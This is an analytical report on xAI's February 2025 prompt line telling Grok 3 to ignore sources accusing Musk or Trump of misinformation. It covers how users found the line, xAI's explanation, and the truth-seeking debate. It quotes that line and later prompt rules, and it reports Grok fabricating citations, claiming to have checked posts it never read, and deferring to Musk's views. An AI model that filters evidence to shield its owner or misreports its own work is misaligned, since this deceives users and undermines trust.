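# Grok's hidden instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of misinformation (February 2025)

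## What the instruction said and how users found it

In February 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok 3, a chatbot released less than a week earlier, had been instructed to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." On 23 February, Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt and said it had already reversed the change. The incident started arguments about who was responsible, Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and how much public prompts protect users.

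### Grok 3 and the text around a question

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company. It launched the first Grok in November 2023 and announced Grok 3 on Monday 17 February 2025, in a livestream. According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), Musk told viewers to "expect some imperfections at first", since the reasoning model was a beta and still in training. The company's own announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), followed two days later. Paying subscribers could use the model on X and on Grok.com straight away, and other users were to get it with usage limits.

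Musk owned both xAI and X (formerly Twitter), and Grok ran inside X. Like other chatbots, Grok could search the web, but it could also draw on X users' posts, which Columbia Journalism Review identified as its distinguishing feature. VentureBeat describes Musk as a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign and as head of the "Department of Government Efficiency" (DOGE), a new federal agency tasked with reducing deficits and dismantling departments. Anyone who asked Grok about falsehoods on X was therefore quite likely to be asking about Musk, who owned both the chatbot and the network, or Trump, the president he was working for.

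Before every conversation, a chatbot's developer gives the model a text called the system prompt, which tells it how to behave. Users normally do not see this text. Grok gets a second set of instructions, the search prompt, only when it searches. The search prompt tells it how to handle the web pages and X posts it finds. During a search, the model takes in both prompts, the search results and the user's question as one long input, so a sentence in either prompt can change the answer.

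Grok 3 also let users see its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, by pressing a button marked "Think". xAI advertised this reasoning as completely open to inspection, which was an overstatement. eWeek reported that Musk had said some of the model's "thoughts" would stay hidden so that competitors could not use them to train their own models. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says that the model shows some of its reasoning and obscures the rest.

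### From 17 to 23 February

Grok had already been naming Musk as a source of misinformation before Grok 3. *Elon Musk's AI turns on him* (Morris, 2024) reported that when a user asked an earlier version in November 2024 who spread the most misinformation on X, it described Musk as "one of the most significant spreaders". Grok 3 gave much the same answer. ForkLog's *Grok Labels Elon Musk as Chief Misinformation Spreader* (2025), published on 21 February, reproduces a list with Musk first, followed by Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the broadcaster Alex Jones and the Russian state channel RT. In another exchange that week, a user asked which three people were harming America most, and Grok picked Musk, Trump and the vice president, JD Vance.

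Users then asked Grok who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it put Trump first. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that The Verge, a technology news site, asked a version of the question about influence over public discourse and technology, and Grok named Musk. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure" and announced a fix.

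The fix was a sentence added to the system prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok* (2025), a long blog post on the model's first days, notes that the sentence was absent on 20 February and present on the 21st. Al-Sibai reports in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources* that when a user asked which people ought to be put to death, the sentence required Grok to reply that an AI is "not allowed to make that choice." This dealt with one question circulating on X but not with the cause of the model's answer, and xAI's engineers said a permanent repair would follow once they had found that cause.

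On Sunday 23 February a user who posts about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls (@lefthanddraft) published screenshots with the line about Musk and Trump. Babuschkin replied on X the same day. Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) reproduces his main post, in which he attributed the line to "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help" and said xAI "immediately reverted it" once people had pointed it out. In another post he added that the employee had come from OpenAI, xAI's rival.

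### The archived conversation

An archived copy survives of one conversation that shows the instruction. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025), written for Euronews's fact-checking desk, Euroverify, describes the conversation. In a single message, the user asked Grok to name the biggest disinformation spreader on X and to print all the instructions it followed in finding sources for that answer.

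Grok had to search for material to answer the first request, and according to Walls, the line was in the prompt that comes with search results. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) also places it in the chatbot's search instructions. Mowshowitz uses the term "system prompt", as do many other reports, including VentureBeat's and eWeek's. Babuschkin's post mentions a change to "the prompt" without specifying which one. Walls's version deserves more weight because he published the line and because that location fits a rule that concerns only sources. If he was right, the line had no effect on conversations where Grok did not search, and a reader who checked only the system prompt would have missed it.

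Grok responded to the second request by printing a list of rules, including the line about Musk and Trump. eWeek observed that many of the rules had no basis in anything the user had typed. Some accounts say users found the line in Grok's chain of thought. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) says users switched on "Think" and read the rule in the model's reasoning, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) quotes a similar description from Business Insider. Both versions can be true, since more than one user posted about the line.

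Grok replied that it lacked enough current data to name anyone definitively, but that "based on reach and influence, Elon Musk is a notable contender."

The rule was narrower than much of the commentary suggested, so Grok could follow it and still name Musk in an answer. It required Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, whatever their quality, and it covered only those two people. It did not forbid Grok to name either man or order it to deny anything. The sources behind the list that ForkLog published show the likely effect. They included a Rolling Stone timeline about Musk, Twitter and misinformation and a Guardian report on a study of Trump and election misinformation. Grok would have had to ignore both, but the rule, on its face, allowed it to use an NPR piece about vaccine hoaxes on Facebook and Twitter.

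Nobody outside xAI could see how the model applied the rule, so the reason it still named Musk has to be inferred. The most likely explanation is that the rule affected only the text that a search retrieved, and not what Grok had learned in training from years of writing. Grok could ignore every article that accused Musk and still produce his name from what it had learned about him. The wording of the reply fits this explanation, since it refers to Musk's reach and influence and cites no accusation. The complaint about a lack of current data fits too, as it would be expected if the model had just set aside the most relevant results.

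Mowshowitz similarly argues that Grok's view of Musk and Trump was consistent across questions and individual posts, so it seemed to be part of the model's general picture of the world and could not have come from a few bad search results. xAI would have had to change the model's training to alter that view, and he did not expect this to be easy for a model that also had access to live information.

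Grok may simply have followed the rule imperfectly, as models often do, or its search may have returned pages about Musk's huge audience that made no accusation and so passed the filter. The Decoder found that Grok's political answers also varied with the phrasing of the question and, to some extent, at random. In TheWrap's *Grok Response*, the entrepreneur Linus Ekenstam asks the same question about the biggest disinformation spreader and gets the unqualified answer "Elon Musk". One conversation with the rule in place therefore cannot show how much the rule softened the answer.

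### Whether the line was real

A list of instructions that a chatbot prints about itself is weak evidence of its actual instructions, because a language model that has no such list, or only part of one, can make up a plausible one. Grok 3 often made up other kinds of information. Columbia Journalism Review gave it quotations from two hundred news articles and asked for the publisher, the date and a link. It identified the right article 21 percent of the time, got every detail right in five cases, and never declined to answer. Of the links it supplied, 102 led to error pages. A reader's comment on *Grok Grok* points to a similar case. A user asked Grok to check Musk's last thousand posts for accuracy and received a confident verdict, but according to the commenter, the record of the model's activity showed that it had looked at nothing on X and had drawn on unrelated articles.

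Scepticism was reasonable in the first hours after Walls's post, because Grok might have invented the rule shown in the screenshot.

Several X users pointed to the line, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. This is some evidence that the line was real, because a prompt invented by the model tends to come out differently each time. The technology news site TechCrunch also reproduced the behaviour. United Nations University's *Grok 3's Brush with Censorship* (2025) gives a second-hand and a little imprecise account, in which the chain of thought instructs Grok not to mention Musk and Trump at all, a broader rule than the one in the screenshots. Most of the news stories describe the same few posts, so their number adds little evidence.

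We know that the instruction was real because xAI admitted it. Babuschkin confirmed the change, called it "obviously not in line with our values" and said that xAI had removed it, although the company had every reason to claim that Grok had hallucinated the instruction, and people would easily have believed that. The main post has since disappeared from X, but the programmer Simon Willison has a screenshot of it on his weblog, and the text he gives matches the one in Windows Central. The posts that the press quoted confirm a "problematic prompt" without repeating its words, so the only source for the exact wording is still what Grok printed. However, Babuschkin was answering people who had quoted that wording to him, and he did not correct it.

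Later tests are mainly evidence that the instruction was removed. Nolan asked Grok the question for Fortune, and it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation". Al-Sibai, at the news site Futurism, also asked for Grok's instructions and found none telling it to ignore sources. Euroverify got the same result when it retested Grok in early March, and by then Grok was naming Musk without hedging.

Euroverify also asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction. Grok first denied it, then described the affair as "a blip—something temporary that got rolled back fast." Neither reply is strong evidence, because a model does not normally retain prompts it no longer receives, and the second reply probably came from news coverage that Grok had found by searching.

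Grok's answers had changed since March when The Decoder tried again on 13 April. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify, even when the tester rephrased the question. The Decoder suspected a deliberate modification, but this time it had no instruction text as evidence, so the cause could equally have been a change in training.

### How long it was live

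Nobody has published when the line was added. Babuschkin's quoted posts give neither the time nor the number of conversations affected. The ForkLog article, published around midday on 21 February, included a Grok answer that drew openly on two sources the rule would have excluded, so either the line was not yet there or Grok was not following it. According to xAI, the line was gone by the end of 23 February, which means it was in place for a little over two days at most, and possibly only some hours. This rough estimate assumes that xAI changed the prompt for everyone at once, which companies do not always do.

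The number of people it reached is even harder to guess. Grok was popular that week, and Nolan reports that it had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. But if Walls was right about where the line was, it could matter only when Grok ran a search and the results included a source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. It is also unclear whether the line applied on both X and Grok.com, and whether it was present when "Think" was off. If it came with the search results, the button probably only let users see the line and didn't affect whether it applied.

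## xAI's explanation and the dispute over responsibility

Babuschkin gave xAI's explanation in a series of short replies to users on X. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and did not yet understand xAI's culture changed the prompt without asking anyone, trying to help after negative posts on X. He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI removed the line once users reported it, and that the employee would keep their job. Outsiders could check only the removal. The rest depends almost entirely on Babuschkin's word, and parts of his account are hard to reconcile.

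### How well the claims hold up

The removal is well supported, since the journalists who tested Grok afterwards did not find the line.

Nolan quotes Babuschkin's denial about Musk in full: "Elon was not involved at any point." As head of engineering, Babuschkin could probably find out who had edited the prompt. He was less likely to know everything Musk had said to others at the company, and he had an obvious reason to protect its owner. Nobody has published evidence against the denial, but it could be true even if an employee acted on what they thought Musk wanted.

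eWeek quotes Babuschkin on the employee's motive: "They saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help." This is plausible because xAI had just dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and a new employee could easily have concluded that this was how the company handled embarrassing answers.

But Babuschkin did not explain whom the change would help. The Independent wrote that it was unclear whether the change was meant to stop users from getting Grok to accuse Musk of spreading disinformation. The instruction's wording suggests that it was, because someone who thought Grok relied on bad sources would more likely have written a rule about source quality.

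The remark about OpenAI is the least informative part of xAI's explanation. xAI has not named the employee or said when they joined, and Babuschkin did not identify anything in OpenAI's culture that would lead someone to shield Musk from criticism. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, broken with it in 2018 and later sued it, so blaming a former OpenAI employee suited xAI. Other users pointed out that Babuschkin had worked at OpenAI too. At most, the remark suggests that the employee was new and did not know how xAI expected employees to behave.

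Babuschkin wrote about the employee's job, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." The employee is anonymous, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether they stayed at the company.

### Unapproved, unreviewed or against the rules

Nolan called the prompt change "unapproved", and Al-Sibai wrote that the employee had allegedly acted without permission. xAI used a similar word, "unauthorised", about a later incident. Such words can mean that a company policy forbade the change, that no superior approved it, or that nobody reviewed it before it reached users. One of these can be true without the others, as when a manager orders a change that skips review or a reviewer passes a change that breaks company policy.

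Babuschkin said no superior had approved the instruction. In a post that VentureBeat reproduces, he wished the employee "would have talked to me or asked for confirmation". That reads as a complaint about the employee's judgement, and it leaves open whether xAI required employees to ask. He also said the instruction did not fit xAI's values, but the posts quoted in the press do not mention a policy against it.

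Software companies normally have a second person review a code change before it reaches users. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the code reviewers had missed this one. The Decoder likewise reported that the review process had missed it before a larger update went live. Both outlets paraphrase him, so his exact words may have been more careful. If they are right, though, at least one colleague could have stopped the change during review, which is hard to reconcile with the employee acting "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

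The larger update could explain how both statements are true. The employee may have included the line among many other changes without pointing it out, and a reviewer may have approved the whole batch without reading it closely. The employee would then have asked for a routine check, but not whether this particular line was a good idea. "Missed" may also have been a loose way of saying that the change never went to a reviewer.

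xAI either had a check that failed or let people change the prompt without one. Both possibilities put some of the responsibility on the company. The batch version also makes the reviewer's mistake quite a bad one, because the line was a plain English sentence with the owner's name in it, and nobody needed technical knowledge to see the problem.

### The replies to Babuschkin

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI employee, asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. VentureBeat quotes the question but gives no reply from Babuschkin, whose statement about reviewers comes closest to answering it. De Kraker accepted Babuschkin's account and found it alarming. Another user, Chet Long, thought it was untrue, and replied to De Kraker that of course people could not make such changes without review and that Babuschkin was doing damage control.

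De Kraker had a grievance against xAI. Windows Central reports that he resigned before Grok 3's release, after the company told him to delete a post ranking AI models for coding, including Grok 3, or be fired. If his account is right, xAI threatened to fire one person for a post about Grok but forgave another for secretly changing how Grok handled criticism of its owner. The cases differ because De Kraker refused to delete his post, while xAI could remove the instruction itself. Still, the contrast does not support Babuschkin's suggestion that the instruction went against the company's culture.

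Joanne Jang of OpenAI urged a blameless review, in which a company works out how its procedures let a mistake through instead of looking for a culprit. This is a sensible standard here because if one new hire could make the change, another could do the same, whatever happened to the first. Babuschkin had done nearly the opposite by saying publicly where the employee used to work, which may have been enough for colleagues to identify them.

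Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of scapegoating an employee. Soto worked for a rival and posted an email he had written turning down an xAI recruiter, so he was not neutral. Babuschkin's remark that people make mistakes softens the charge a little, but xAI's public explanation was still mostly about what one junior employee had done wrong.

Babuschkin did push back against some critics. Al-Sibai describes a user who complained that Musk kept calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a swindler while his own AI had been told to disregard sources that said the same of Musk. Babuschkin answered that the user was "over-indexing" on one employee's change, or reading too much into it. He added that the system was "working as it should", because users had been able to see the prompt and object. He was defending how xAI found the error, without addressing how it got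 into the product.

Mowshowitz made the fullest case that xAI was responsible even if its explanation was entirely true. He gave the company credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly. But he argued that if the employee had not absorbed xAI's culture, then xAI was hiring people who did not understand its culture and letting them push a new prompt on their own. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, asked people to imagine the reaction if someone had found "do not criticize Sam Altman or Joe Biden" in an OpenAI prompt. Mowshowitz took up the comparison and doubted that anyone would have accepted OpenAI blaming a former Google employee who had not yet settled in.

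Mowshowitz is right that a company is responsible for who can edit its chatbot's prompt. But this does not establish how much worse than careless the company's conduct was, which depends partly on why the employee wrote the line.

### Anticipatory compliance or an order

Mowshowitz suspected that the employee had absorbed xAI's culture. He proposed "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent", which means doing what one believes a superior wants without being told to. On this view, the employee knew that Grok was embarrassing Musk, guessed that Musk would like it to stop, and chose the quickest way to stop it. This explanation fits all of Babuschkin's factual claims, including the denial about Musk, and contradicts only his interpretation that the employee had failed to understand the company.

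Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix, and that staff had no good way to provide one in the time available. He thought even Musk's defenders would recognise this as Musk's management style. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* describes a precedent at Twitter. In 2023, Musk was upset that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got 29 million impressions while his own got 9 million. He flew back to the company's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm, after which users saw a flood of his posts.

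Later testimony about xAI suggests something similar. The Decoder's 2026 article *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* includes the statement "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." In a company like that, an employee might well act on a guess about Musk's wishes, or keep quiet about an instruction. But the former employees in the article were mainly complaining about weak safety standards and sexual content, about a year after the February incident. Their accounts don't establish who wrote Grok's hidden instruction or why.

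Public evidence does not show whether the instruction was an honest mistake, an attempt by staff to do what they assumed Musk wanted, or an order from Musk. All three would have produced the same sentence in the prompt. xAI has not released the record of edits, the reviewer's comments or the staff's messages from that week, which might show which explanation is correct. If Babuschkin was telling the truth and knew the facts, his denial clearly rules out only an explicit order from Musk.

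### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Less than three months later, xAI had to explain another change to Grok's prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted. Newsday (2025) describes how Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true, and Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had deliberately added the topic, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

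xAI published a statement late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat reproduces it in full. It says that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and that the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, this broke its internal policies and went against its core values. The statement also says that the change "circumvented" the company's existing code review process.

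Many reports blamed an employee. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, in a reply to xAI's post, although CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions* attributes it to the company. A chatbot has no special information about who edited its prompt. Gizmodo noticed that xAI avoided saying in its statement that an employee made the change. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone and whether it would identify the person, but had received no answer by publication.

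In May, xAI said that the change had broken a policy and avoided review, neither of which Babuschkin had clearly said in February. It gave no motive, did not describe the person responsible, and did not repeat the denial about Musk. Gizmodo guessed that Musk was behind the change but acknowledged that it had no proof, and also suggested that staff might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favour. The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that white crosses lined up in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. That contradiction would have given either Musk or his staff a motive, much as the posts about misinformation would have in February.

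xAI promised more checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems did not catch. It also said that it would publish its prompts. The first promise implies that in mid-May an employee could still get around review, so whatever xAI had done after February had not closed that gap. Making review compulsory might have stopped the May change. It would have done less about February's if reviewers really had seen that update and let it through.

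The monitoring team has a similar weakness, because a team that watched only Grok's answers would probably have missed the February instruction. It made Grok leave sources out, and an answer with a few sources missing looks normal. The problem on 14 May was obvious to anyone reading the replies, because Grok was bringing up South Africa when people asked about baseball.

### What critics drew from the repetition

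The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* compared xAI's May explanation with its February one, and others also noted the resemblance. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, wrote in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* that he didn't know why anyone would trust Grok after this. In his view, the two incidents showed that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to, whatever values their training data contains. He welcomed the monitoring team as a rare investment in safety by Musk, "assuming xAI actually follows through". Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

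His general conclusion is too strong for February, when Grok still named Musk as a contender for biggest disinformation spreader with the instruction in place. But his point about trust doesn't depend on that conclusion. Users could not tell on a given day whether someone at xAI had just rewritten the instructions, and after May it was harder to treat the February change as a fluke.

In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta said that May was the second time xAI had blamed a "lone wolf move", a phrase she took from Grok. She contrasted xAI with Google, whose Gemini image generator had produced images of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers in early 2024. The senior vice-president in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained what had happened and apologised. Musk had not acknowledged Grok's South Africa replies when DiResta wrote.

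DiResta wanted companies to keep public versions of their prompts, record what their models produce, and disclose when they adjust a model by hand because of the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. Disclosure bears most directly on responsibility, since a company would have to say whether its executives ordered a change. It would not have revealed the February instruction if the employee acted alone, because xAI's management would have had nothing to disclose.

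### No fuller account of February

xAI does not appear to have published anything more detailed about the February change than Babuschkin's posts and similar brief remarks on X. It has shown that it can do better. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, the company tested its instructions to find which ones had caused them, and Willison quotes the three lines that it identified. For February there is still no public record of who reviewed the update or what the reviewer saw.

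The employee has apparently never spoken publicly. Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). He does not seem to have returned to the subject since.

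## Whether the instruction contradicted xAI's claim to seek the truth

Babuschkin said the instruction did not fit xAI's values, and the value Musk has advertised most is truth. Six days before users found the instruction, Musk had introduced Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking". The instruction contradicted that description on the subject it covered. How seriously it did so depends on what the phrase means, because Musk and xAI have used it for several different promises.

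### What Musk and xAI have meant by the phrase

Musk made an early version of this claim in April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He wanted to build it partly because he thought an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. He also complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct.

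At xAI's launch talk that July, Musk described the company's purpose as "just trying to understand the universe" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). xAI's summary of the talk, which a forum user copied into the thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, comes closest to defining truth-seeking. According to the summary, Musk wanted an AI that would minimise the error between what one thinks is true and what is actually true. He also thought it dangerous to train an AI not to say what it believed, and expected xAI's policy on this to attract criticism.

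At the Grok 3 launch, Musk said that xAI sought truth "even if that truth is sometimes at odds with what is politically correct" (The Star, *Musk launches ‘scary smart’ AI chatbot*, 2025). At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, he called truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety, according to VentureBeat. Miller's *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (2026) reports that by March 2026 he was promoting Grok 4.20 as "BASED", slang for stating unfashionable opinions without apology.

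Musk's phrase can mean that Grok weighs evidence impartially, that it reaches correct answers, or that it refuses to soften answers for political reasons. xAI has used the first meaning in Grok's instructions. Under the Grok 4 system prompt, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), Grok may pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tries to force a partisan answer.

A chatbot can keep a promise to defy mainstream opinion while breaking a promise to seek the truth. In May 2025, a user asked Grok how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Grok gave the historians' figure of about six million, then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". That skepticism was badly wrong. xAI blamed a programming error, but a column on NDTV argued that Grok was following its prompt, which had told it to doubt reliable sources.

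The February instruction most clearly broke the promise of impartiality. Ignoring sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation could make Grok more accurate only if those accusations were misleading. The instruction probably also softened Grok's answers, but the only evidence for this is one hedged reply. xAI's 2023 summary promised much more than a willingness to offend the left. This weakens the defense that shielding Musk and Trump was consistent with seeking the truth because Musk usually contrasts truth with political correctness.

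### Choosing sources by their conclusions

VentureBeat reported that critics saw a conflict of interest in the instruction. Their fuller argument has three premises:

- A truth-seeking system judges sources by their reliability.
- The instruction discarded sources because of what they concluded about two named people.
- One of those people owned the company.

A source's conclusion can sometimes be a reason to distrust it. An article saying that the Earth is flat loses credibility because we have overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. But nobody at xAI had offered comparable evidence that Musk did not spread misinformation. When users asked Grok whether he did, the rule removed evidence that he did before Grok could weigh it.

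Suppose a search finds ten equally good articles about Musk's posts, some accusing him of spreading misinformation and the others clearing him. The rule removes every article that accuses him, so the remaining articles all clear him, whether there are nine of them or only one. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of whether he spreads misinformation. The rule also left in place accusations against everyone except Musk and Trump, which would tilt any comparison of who spreads the most misinformation in Musk's favour.

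The instruction directly supports the second premise because it covered "all sources" that made the accusation. Musk's ownership of xAI isn't needed to show a contradiction, since a rule protecting someone unconnected to the company would have distorted Grok's answers just as much. But an innocent reason for such a rule would have been easier to believe.

The instruction was at fault because it excluded sources for accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, regardless of the sources' accuracy. A rule to ignore a website known to fabricate stories would be compatible with truth-seeking, because it would depend on the site's record and apply equally to stories praising Musk.

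xAI's patch for the death-penalty questions was different again. It restricted what Grok could answer without hiding any evidence from it, and no collection of sources can settle who deserves to die. Users could also see that Grok was declining to answer. The patch fits poorly with the promise not to soften answers, but it did not bias Grok's view of any fact.

A rule to ignore every source that criticised Grok's owner would be incompatible with seeking the truth. The February instruction was a narrower version of that rule, extended to Trump. Grok could still use sources that criticised Musk's companies or his work in government, which limited the damage, but it was told to ignore all sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation.

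Dean Ball compared the instruction to an imaginary OpenAI prompt forbidding criticism of Altman or Biden. The comparison helps readers check their own political bias, since anyone who would condemn that prompt but excuse xAI's is probably reacting to the names. It is a little unfair to xAI, because Grok could still name Musk. A closer match would be an order for ChatGPT to ignore sources accusing Altman or Biden of spreading misinformation. Musk, who had accused OpenAI of political training since 2023, would be very unlikely to accept that as truth-seeking.

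### Replies in xAI's favour

"Misinformation" is a contested label that combines a claim that a statement is false with a judgement about whether the falsehood matters and who is to blame. xAI could reasonably have wanted Grok not to repeat such a label on a newspaper's authority. But a rule written for that purpose would have covered everyone and required Grok to check the underlying statements. This instruction did not cover Robert F. Kennedy Jr. or Alex Jones, who were on the same list of alleged misinformation spreaders as Musk.

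Musk also considers the media and much of the web biased. Jones reports that Musk blamed Grok's left-leaning answers on training data such as traditional media and public web pages. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, quotes a 2025 post in which he called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". When the instruction came to light, The Decoder predicted that Musk could use this kind of argument to justify purging critical sources.

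The argument has some merit, because ten newspapers that repeat one another's mistake don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. But that would be a reason to discount those newspapers on every subject, or to have Grok examine Musk's posts directly, which it could do. The instruction still let Grok use their reporting on everyone else, and it also excluded accusations from sources unconnected to the press.

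xAI did not use either defence and disowned the line instead, which is to its credit. If "maximally truth-seeking" describes an aim, one lapse does not show that the company never had the aim, just as a newspaper can value accuracy and still print corrections. But Musk was also describing a product that people were already using, and for as long as the instruction was live, the description was wrong about how Grok handled these accusations.

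According to VentureBeat, Walls, the user who published the line, also noted that Musk was working for the government, so the instruction might raise First Amendment problems and turn xAI into a "propaganda arm of the U.S. government". The First Amendment restricts the government, and a private company can generally slant its own product. A challenger would have to show that the government was responsible for the instruction, for instance because officials had pressured xAI or Musk had used his public office to impose it. Musk's holding a government job while owning xAI would not be enough. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved, which, if true, would rule out the most obvious basis for such a case.

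### Later changes to Grok's prompt

Later prompts are better evidence of what xAI wanted than any single answer from Grok, because their wording is public. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI updated the prompt in May 2025 to warn Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI went further and told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes another new line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted praise of Hitler.

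The July line about the media was milder than the February instruction. It named nobody, applied only to subjective viewpoints, and did not tell Grok to ignore anything. But it still required Grok to presume that those viewpoints were biased when they came from the media, and did not require the same for posts on X. Before xAI added the line, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR says was true. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a change.

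The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's system prompt affected its political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July, according to the result quoted in FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

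The reporters changed the prompt and asked the same questions again, so the results are good evidence that xAI's wording shifted Grok's answers politically. They do not show that the later answers were less true, since a move to the right could correct an earlier slant. The change in the answer on political violence is more troubling. With the May prompt, Grok did not pick a side, but in July it associated the left with more violent incidents.

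WBUR (2025) describes another case, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation and Musk said he would "fix that by morning." Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's. The question has no single correct answer, so the change is weak evidence about Grok's accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with impartiality.

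Grok 4, released on 9 July, showed that the model could favour Musk's opinions without an instruction to do so. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test by Simon Willison, who asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. Grok consulted a wider range of sources when asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

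Nothing in the published prompt told Grok to consult Musk. Willison thought Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred from this that Musk's views were relevant to its own. xAI later gave much the same account. It said the behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

On 15 July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025). This is strong evidence in the company's favour, because the new line was meant to stop Grok deferring to Musk, whereas the February line had protected him from criticism.

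Willison also found a less reassuring new instruction. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, it stated that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and told Grok to avoid searching. xAI had a sensible reason for adding it, because Grok had searched for its own surname and found a meme calling it "MechaHitler". But "behaviour" is broad enough to cover whether Grok had ever shielded Musk, and a user who asked about that might get an answer that ignored all the reporting on the subject. The rule at least excluded flattering articles along with critical ones.

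The public record of prompts may be incomplete, since xAI left some of the July instructions out of the set it published.

### Training and changes in answers

Outsiders know much less about how xAI trained Grok. According to Jones, Business Insider reported in late February 2025, based on internal documents and employee interviews, that xAI was training Grok to push right-wing beliefs and suppress "woke" ideology. If that is accurate, xAI was deliberately steering Grok's politics at about the time Babuschkin disowned the instruction. Musk could reply that xAI was correcting a slant in the training data. That would be compatible with truth-seeking if the training taught Grok to test all claims by the same standard, but not if it rewarded particular political conclusions.

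Grok still disagreed with Musk in March, despite the training. The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking’* reports that Grok contradicted him on immigration and diversity programmes and said Democrats were better for the economy.

In April, when Grok stopped naming Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation, The Decoder also found answers that cast doubt on the definition of the word. According to Grok, the label might cover opinions that differed from a "mainstream narrative", and the level of threat from climate change "depends on perspective and priorities." Grok's answers still included criticism of Trump, namely that his rhetoric on Ukraine risked legitimising disinformation.

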